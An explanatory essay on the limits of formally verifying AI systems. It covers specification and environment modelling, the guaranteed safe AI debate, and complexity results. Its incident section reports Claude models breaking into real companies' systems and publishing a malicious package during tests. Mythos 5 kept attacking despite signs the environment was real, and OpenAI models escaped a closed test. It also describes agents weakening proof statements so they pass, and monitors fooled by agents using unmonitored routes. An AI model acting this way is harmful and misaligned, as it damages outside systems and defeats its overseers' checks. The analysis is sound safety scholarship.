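Everyone agrees on the right answer when a model multiplies a number by 5, but people can read every message an email agent has sent and still disagree about whether it leaked a record. The five obstacles all concern how to answer an exactly stated question about a system in a known environment. Some critics of verification object that the main difficulty comes earlier. They argue that nobody can write down "harmless" exactly, and that a proof holds only for the environment its author described.

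Engineers knew of this difficulty long before current AI. *Sciduction* (2012), a paper on formal verification, notes that specifications are rarely complete and that a wrong model of the environment can hide bugs. Engineers could spend several months modelling one relatively simple microcontroller to prove limits on timing or power use. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry treat specification and environment modelling as separate challenges, and the company with the email agent can fail at one even if it succeeds at the other.

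### Who is outside the company?

Suppose a freelance accountant keeps the company's books. She has an email address at the company's domain but also works for several other firms. Every month the agent sends her a list of unpaid invoices with the customers' names and addresses. The sales department considers her part of the company, but the legal department doesn't because she has no employment contract.

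Each department can turn its view into an exact specification. Sales defines "outside" by email domain, and legal defines it by employment contract. A verifier can then prove that the agent satisfies the sales department's specification and find a run that violates the legal department's. Both results are correct. A faster computer, a fuller log or more tests would not settle whether the agent leaks, because the departments already agree on everything it does.

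The company could count a person as outside whenever either department does. An agent that passes this stricter rule satisfies both specifications, although the rule also rejects the agent that sends the accountant her invoices. This approach fails when one reading requires what another forbids. Suppose a customer asks which address the company has on file for her. She is outside the company by any definition, so both departments' specifications forbid the agent from telling her. But data protection law may entitle her to an answer, in which case someone has to change the rule.

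### A forwarding rule that the model omits

Now suppose the departments agree that customer records must stay on computers the company controls. Whether the agent meets this requirement depends on what happens to a message after the agent sends it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that verifying such a requirement needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The company's world model might assume that internal mail stays in the mailbox it is sent to, and so omit a rule that forwards one employee's mail to a private account. A proof that no record leaves the company's computers could then be valid under the model, but any record the agent sent to that employee would still leave.

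The company could change the model so that any mailbox may forward mail anywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for human behaviour in general, where the model lists everything a person might do and the verifier has to check each possibility. The new model would include that employee's mailbox, but no agent that sends a record to a colleague could pass verification. The company may do better to make the old assumption true by blocking automatic forwarding on the mail server and checking that setting every day.

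Another option is to give the assumption a probability. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 100,000 per email and the agent handles 2,000 emails a day, the guaranteed probability falls to about 90 percent after five days and 37 percent after fifty. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is hard when the most likely error is one that nobody has thought of.

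### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to equip AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They call this guaranteed safe AI, and they accept that "harm" is vague. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a detailed model of what people do with advice. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would have to identify the chatbot's beliefs from its neural network. A measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once a system optimises for the proxy.

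They also argue that a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody can define exactly which images show a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep a minimum distance from every object.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs are about systems of symbols, and that nobody can model the physical and social world well enough to get strong guarantees about it. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification on the lander's software. Their proof covered bugs in the code but not the landing itself. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

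The gap is much wider in biology. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds also says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, while supporting the use of verified software.

These comparisons are a strong argument against any proof that a DNA synthesis machine can never produce something harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That proof needs a list of forbidden sequences and a model of the machine, but no model of the human body. It would not cover a new virus missing from the list. Much of the disagreement comes from moving between these two goals, because the narrower one is easier to prove but addresses less of the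 original worry.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the resulting guarantees would be strong enough to be useful. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

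### The programme in 2026

The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI may do. It cancelled a plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He expected the first convincing demonstration to be a formally verified firewall.

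Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, due to end in late 2027, has moved £18 million into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. It will apply them to cybersecurity first. Ammann expects that people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The planned tools therefore include monitors that compare what a running system observes with the model of its environment.

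Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives Dickson's objection as a reason for the change. But the new focus is close to what Dickson recommends, because a firewall deals mostly with data in known formats. A successful proof about a firewall would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that anyone can model people well enough.

### Is alignment a property at all?

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the world, while Großmann questions whether alignment is even a well-defined property. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later cause severe harm, anyone who judges by consequences will call the same system misaligned. Großmann argues that people must set the target in advance to avoid this conflict.

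But people disagree about what the target should be, and their behaviour reveals only part of what they want. The target also changes, partly because of AI. For example, the two departments disagree about the accountant, the managers may never have thought about freelancers, and after a year of convenient monthly lists the legal department may accept what it would once have rejected.

This argument is strong against using "aligned with human values" as a specification, but much weaker against a rule such as "no message to an address outside the domain contains a field of the customer table". Großmann grants that people can specify targets for narrow tasks. He also objects that a proposal to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is true, but companies and parliaments regularly adopt rules that some of their members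 reject, and a verifier can check such rules despite the disagreement.

### When proofs become cheap

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, report that AI has moved the bottleneck from constructing proofs to writing specifications and models. The October 2026 proofs about open-source libraries were able to use the ready-made property that the program does not crash. For most other properties, somebody has to write the specification, and language models do this unreliably.

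Tolmach and Klaus give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. Researchers asked an AI model to translate a deliberately false step into Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI model's translation required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. The email rule can become provable in the same way. If the model of the environment contains no outside addresses, the theorem that the agent never emails one is true of every agent, including one that would send the whole customer table to a stranger.

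Tolmach and Klaus also cite other studies with similar results. In one, 89.5 percent of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original mathematics. In another, AI-written models of real software scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the code. Rewarding an AI agent for finished proofs can make its statements less faithful, because weakening a statement is often easier than finding the bug that makes it false. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the figures come from other people's tests.

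### Tests that were connected to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes what a wrong model of the environment can do. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, knew this.

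One fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company online and broke into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In a similar case, Meta confirmed that an evaluator's misconfiguration had given one of its models internet access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence*.

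The implicit safety argument for Anthropic's exercises was that the machines had no outside connection, so nothing a model did on them could harm an outside system. This argument is valid for any model, however dangerous, because its only assumption is that the machines are isolated. It therefore gave no protection once that assumption was false. Testing the assumption would have taken little effort. Anthropic writes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, and watching the logs during the tests, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

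The exercises also lacked a specification, because no prompt stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. When Anthropic later re-ran parts of Opus 4.7's transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead with it significantly less often.

In July Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised that judgement in September, after finding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their task. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful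 action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply of evaluations rather than four separate models. That explains how the models got online, and Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened on isolated machines. But the open connection doesn't explain why Mythos 5 kept going. The model also took unauthorised actions in another test, mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

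A false belief about the environment can also mislead the verifier. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Based on the model's reasoning, the monitor concluded that the environment was simulated and that the attack was therefore harming nobody.

### A sixth obstacle or a precondition?

There is a good case for treating missing specifications and wrong environment models as a sixth obstacle. A verifier with unlimited computing power, a complete view of the agent, unlimited tests and no opponent would face none of the other five, but it still could not determine whether the accountant is outside the company. The sixth obstacle also has its own remedies, such as a management decision or an inspection of the mail server.

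The argument against this is that all five obstacles make it hard to answer an exact question. Until the company defines "outside", it has not asked an exact question, so the verifier has no correct verdict to reach. In the forwarding rule example, the verifier answers correctly about the company as the model describes it.

"Precondition" is the better description, though the reasons differ for the environment and the specification. "No mailbox forwards mail outside" is itself a property of a system, the company's mail server, so checking it can run into the same obstacles as checking any other property. The auditor may have no access to employees' settings, may look at only 50 of 5,000 mailboxes, or may face an employee who switches the forwarding rule off during the audit. An assumption can also fail under attack. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test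 by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Errors in the environment model therefore don't need to be listed as a separate obstacle. They arise when somebody runs into one of the five obstacles while checking an assumption, or never checks it. Each check rests on further assumptions, so the company eventually has to rely on some that it has not proved.

Finding out what the managers want from the agent is also partly a problem of limited observation. But settling the disagreement between the sales and legal departments takes someone with the authority to decide whether the accountant may receive the list, because the departments don't disagree about any fact that a verifier could establish. If the company treated their disagreement as a sixth obstacle, it might look for a better verifier instead.

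## Telling the obstacles apart and how they combine

Once the company has decided whether the accountant counts as outside and has blocked forwarding on its mail server, it has an exact question about its agent. If it still cannot answer that question, it needs to know which obstacle is preventing it, because the remedy for one obstacle often does not help with another.

### Asking what would remove the obstacle

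The company can imagine having something it lacks and ask whether it could then reach a correct verdict. With unlimited computing time, it would get the result of every calculation that eventually ends. With full access, it could read the agent's weights and code and see everything the agent does. It could also imagine running as many tests as it likes. Finally, it could imagine that the agent is indifferent, meaning that nobody built it with the check in mind and it behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.

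Undecidability remains after all four. No method gives the right verdict on every agent that can run arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. The company can only change the question, for example by limiting it to agents with a fixed amount of memory.

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Methods that fit | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | None of the four | Restrict the design, use a sound checker that may answer "don't know", or look for a proof about one agent | The checker rejects safe agents, or nobody finds a proof |
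| Intractability | Unlimited computing time | Bounds and splitting, or networks trained to be easy to verify | The time runs out, or the proof covers only small changes to an input |
| Limited observation | Full access | Fuller logs, access to the weights, or known facts about the agent | Records leave by a route that nobody thought to log |
| Bounded resources | More tests | Random tests, importance sampling, or extrapolation | Failures are rarer than the tests can detect, or conditions change |
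| Adversary | An indifferent agent | Random audits, interactive proofs, or debate | An audit misses a single leak, or a judge makes a mistake |

A shortage of computing time is sometimes hard to tell apart from a shortage of tests. If the company runs the agent on its own computers and limits the length of emails, it could in principle test every possible email, so unlimited tests would settle the same question as unlimited calculation. One way to tell the two shortages apart is to check whether the company already has the information that determines the answer. If it has the weights and code, it lacks only the calculation. If the vendor runs the agent and charges for every test, the answer depends on replies the company has not yet seen.

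The company can also test for obstacles in practice by doubling a verifier's time limit, adding a column to the log, running another 10,000 tests, or replacing the test emails without telling the vendor. If the result changes, that points to an obstacle. An unchanged result is weaker evidence that the obstacle is absent, since doubling the time makes little difference to a calculation that needs a billion times more.

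### Four versions of the email agent

Suppose the agent writes small programs to sort its mail, and a gatekeeper must approve each one before it runs. The gatekeeper can read the full text of every program, and nobody is trying to fool it. It still cannot be right about every program, so the obstacle is undecidability. More computers will not remove this obstacle, but a rule that stops every program after a million steps will if the programs take no outside input, because the gatekeeper can then try each one in a sandbox.

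Another agent is a single neural network that reads emails of up to 1,000 tokens and chooses among 50 standard replies, one of which includes a customer record. The company has the weights and wants to know whether any email triggers that reply. Trying every possible email would answer the question, but there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them, too many to try, so the obstacle is intractability. The company could wait for better verifiers, but deleting the reply would be a better solution.

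A third vendor's agent has handled three million test emails without a leak, and the log recorded everything. For an agent that wasn't designed around the tests, the rule of three would put the leak rate below one email in a million, with 95% confidence. But this vendor had a copy of the test emails while building the agent and could have designed it to pass them. The obstacle is therefore an adversary, and repeating the same tests would add nothing. The company needs emails that the vendor has never seen, or random checks of the agent's real messages.

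The last agent leaks on one email in a million, and it leaks through web requests, which the log does not record. The company has run 10,000 tests and seen no leaks. If it adds web requests to the log and repeats the tests, there is a 99 percent chance that no leak occurs. If it keeps the old log and runs three million tests, about three leaks occur, but the log records none of them. If it logs web requests and runs three million tests, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing a leak.

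So an obstacle can be present even if its remedy alone changes nothing. The company can find every obstacle by imagining that it has all the remedies except one. With unlimited tests but only the old log, it still could not reach a verdict on this agent, so limited observation is an obstacle. With a complete log but only 10,000 tests, it could not reach one either, so bounded resources are also an obstacle.

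### Are computation and information independent?

Agarwal argues that the barriers of computation and information are independent, so removing either one leaves the other in place.

If P equaled NP, verifying ReLU networks would be fast. But a verifier that sends a limited number of queries still couldn't distinguish the system with threshold 0.04 from the one with threshold 0.06 unless a query fell between those values. Suppose instead that an oracle, an imaginary device that is always right, could provide an input on which any two given systems differ. The verifier would still have to decide whether the system is aligned, which is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

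The conclusion is right, but the threshold example does not support it. The verifier knows that an aligned system has a threshold of at most 0.05, so it can send the input 0.05. If the output is 1, the input exceeds the threshold and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the system is misaligned, unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. One query with almost no calculation is enough in every other case, although Agarwal writes that the verifier would have to evaluate the system on a continuous range of inputs.

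Agarwal also shows that any n queries leave a gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere between 0 and 1. If the limit for alignment lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier must reject every system in the aligned half. For example, with nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a limit of 0.05, it rejects every system with a threshold between 0 and 0.05. But Agarwal chooses the limit after the queries, and a verifier normally has the specification before it starts.

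Limited observation and intractability can each occur without the other, so neither is just a consequence of the other. Two agents from earlier sections show this. One leaks only when an email contains a secret code word. However fast its computer is, a verifier that can only send emails cannot tell this agent from a safe one until it happens to send that word. The other agent has instructions that promise the customer table to anyone who solves a difficult 3-SAT formula. The company can read those instructions in full and lacks only the computation needed to tell whether the agent is safe.

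An experiment in the same paper shows how easy it is to confuse them. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for boxes covering up to 49 percent of the square and gave no verdict on larger ones. Agarwal presents the failure on the whole square as an unavoidable result of missing information. But the verifier had all the weights and only needed a better calculation. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a computer can check them all exactly in a moment.

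### Are several obstacles one phenomenon?

Gumbau Mezquita takes nearly the opposite view and treats finite tests, limited time and restricted observation as instances of "one phenomenon". He considers verifiers that judge a system only by its behaviour on a finite set of inputs within a time limit. He calls such a verifier faithful if it passes every system that behaves correctly on those inputs. He proves that every faithful verifier can keep passing a system that changes over time and violates the property at every stage.

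Suppose the company tests the email agent on a list of 1,000 emails and adds another 1,000 every month. If the agent is updated each month to handle only the emails on the current list correctly and leak on all others, it will pass every monthly test without ever being safe.

A shared effect of these obstacles is that, even when a company's check finds no leak, everything the company saw may fit both a safe agent and a leaking one. This can happen because the company ran too few tests or because its log recorded too little.

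However, the proof covers less than the phrase suggests. The definition includes a time limit, but the proof doesn't need it, because the agent would fool even a verifier with unlimited time to think about its observations. The agent also has to know in advance which emails are on the list. If the company wrote new emails after each update, this agent would leak on the first one. The theorem is therefore about finite observation combined with an adversary. It also doesn't cover verifiers that read code, which could see that an agent only ever sends a fixed confirmation.

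Gumbau Mezquita discusses time separately. An agent that updates itself may start working before anyone has finished checking the new version. Pausing the agent until the check is done prevents this, but does not let the verifier observe more. Although he gives a unified account of the three obstacles, he accepts that their remedies differ: pausing for lack of time, restricting self-modification or the property for undecidability, and wider observation for blind spots. Removing one obstacle, he writes, leaves the other two "fully in place".

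He then attributes both the lack of time and the blind spots to the PSPACE-hardness of checking a finite system. That explains why a verifier short of time might look at only part of a system's behaviour, but the company's log would lack a column for attachments even if the agent were trivial to analyse.

### Exchanging one obstacle for another

A company that cannot remove an obstacle can sometimes exchange it for another. For example, a company that could not see a network's weights may get access to them, only to find the network too large to analyse. Similarly, limiting a system's memory or input can make an undecidable question decidable, though answering it still takes a lot of computation.

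*The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (Alsmann and Lange, 2025) works this out for state space models, an alternative to the transformer. A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a list of numbers that it updates at each token. The paper examines whether any text makes the model give a certain output, such as the start of a customer record.

Without limits, the question is undecidable. The proof uses a two-counter machine, which can add one to a counter, subtract one, or test whether it is zero. Such a machine can carry out any computation if its counters can grow without limit. Like the agent that checks emails for a correct transcript, the model accepts a text only if the text correctly records the machine running until it halts. The model can check the record because it adds or subtracts one at each token, so its list always contains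 the current counts.

If each number has 8 bits, a counter can hold only 256 values. A machine with 100 internal states and two counters then has at most 100 × 256 × 256 situations, or about 6.6 million, and if it runs for more steps than that, it is repeating itself. With 32 bits, the maximum rises to about 1.8 × 10²¹. The question is now decidable, but the computation needed to answer it grows quickly with the number of bits. For one widely used type of state space model, Alsmann and Lange prove that the question is PSPACE-complete when the number of bits is fixed.

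Limiting the length of the text instead makes the question NP-complete, if running time is measured against the length of the longest permitted text. The question can look much harder when running time is measured against the length of the problem statement, because a limit of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write. By that measure, *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* proves that the same question about transformers is NEXPTIME-complete, the exponential-time counterpart of NP-complete. Either way, the answer covers only texts within the limit, so the company has to make sure its mail server rejects longer ones.

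In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how to count the inputs that make a network violate a property. Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any violations and whether it contains any compliant inputs. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. For a tiny network with two inputs, each rounded to two decimals, it found that 8,951 of 10,201 possible input pairs violated the property. For larger networks, the number of regions soon becomes unmanageable. They also prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP, since a count also shows whether any violation exists. Sampling reduces the computation but gives a probabilistic answer.

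Their faster method follows only one half after each cut, chosen by a coin toss, and doubles the count it finds there. Suppose 1,000 inputs violate the property, 600 in one half and 400 in the other. The estimate is then either 1,200 or 800, which averages to the correct 1,000. The method places each cut so that the halves contain similar numbers of violations, and stops cutting when it can count the remaining region exactly.

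An estimate that is right on average is more than twice the true number at most half the time, so half the estimate is too high in at most half of all runs. The lowest of ten halved estimates is too high with a probability of at most one in 1,024, which gives the company a lower limit on the number of violations with a known chance of error. Counting compliant inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

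*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) uses sampling and a statistical result about extreme values to find regions where a network is safe. If a computer runs a network on 3,000 random inputs from a region, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 99.9 percent of all inputs in that region give an output no lower than the lowest in the sample. This takes far less computation than a proof, but it allows up to one input in 1,000 to be unsafe, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

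### Combinations that are worse than their parts

Suppose the company has an exact finite-state model of its agent, which behaves partly at random. An attacker can send the agent as many emails as they like. The company wants to know whether some strategy gives the attacker more than a 50 percent chance of eventually obtaining a record.

If the attacker can see the agent's state at every moment, the company can answer the question with a fast algorithm. The best next email then depends only on the current state, so a strategy is a table with one entry per state. If the attacker sees only the agent's replies, or nothing at all, the question is undecidable. The company therefore finds it harder to calculate the risk from an attacker who knows less.

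Researchers call this problem planning in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning is P-complete with full observation, and Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable with partial observation or none. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* contrasts these two results. The table combines them with results for a fixed number of steps from *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026).

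| What the planner sees | Fixed number of steps | Unlimited number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | In P | In P |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | Undecidable |
| Nothing | NP-complete | Undecidable |

Neither a hidden state nor an unlimited number of emails is enough alone. If the attacker may send only 100 emails, there are finitely many strategies to compare, even when the state is hidden. If the attacker can see the full state, unlimited emails cause no difficulty, because the table of best moves stays the same size. But an attacker who cannot see the state has to rely on the whole history of the exchange, and *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that nobody can set a limit in advance on how long a successful plan may be.

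No algorithm can estimate, even roughly, the best chance of success in every planning problem where the planner sees nothing. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) turns any two-counter machine into such a problem. If the machine halts, some plan succeeds with a probability above 90 percent, and if it does not, no plan has more than a 10 percent chance. (Any other two percentages would work as well.) An algorithm that could tell these two cases apart every time would therefore solve the halting problem.

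The company can still get a useful limit on the attacker's chance of success by assuming the attacker sees everything. Extra information never lowers an attacker's best chance, so if this attacker succeeds at most 1 percent of the time, the real one does too. This check is fast and sound, but it will reject some agents that are safe against attackers who see less.

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies how to decide whether a controller has a strategy that makes a system satisfy a rule with probability 1, for example that leaks eventually stop for good. This problem is undecidable in general when the state is hidden. It becomes decidable, even without full observation, if every change of state has some chance of revealing the new state to the controller. Uncertainty then cannot build up forever, and an algorithm only has to track the set of possible states, not their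 exact probabilities. A system with 20 states has about a million such sets.

Belly and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so some cases still need exponential time whether or not P equals NP. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) finds the same for estimating the best long-run average result.

Belly and colleagues prove that the question becomes undecidable again if an opponent also chooses actions and tries to make the rule fail, even though each change of state may still be revealed. They cite a stronger condition that keeps such games decidable: a revelation is certain to come within a fixed number of steps. Against an opponent, the company should therefore prefer a full inspection of the agent every week to one that only has some chance of happening each day.

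Uncertainty about the environment can similarly make a problem computationally harder. With full observation and a fixed number of steps, finding the best strategy is in P if the correct model is given. Bovy and colleagues report that the problem becomes PSPACE-complete if the correct model is known only to be one of several and the strategy must give the best worst-case result.

An adversary also makes gaps in observation far more serious. Suppose records can leave the company by ten routes and the company monitors nine of them. An indifferent agent that leaks five times, choosing a route at random each time, has a one in 100,000 chance of escaping notice. An adversary who knows about the gap uses the tenth route every time and always escapes. The company could prevent this by blocking the tenth route, but not by reading the nine logs more carefully.
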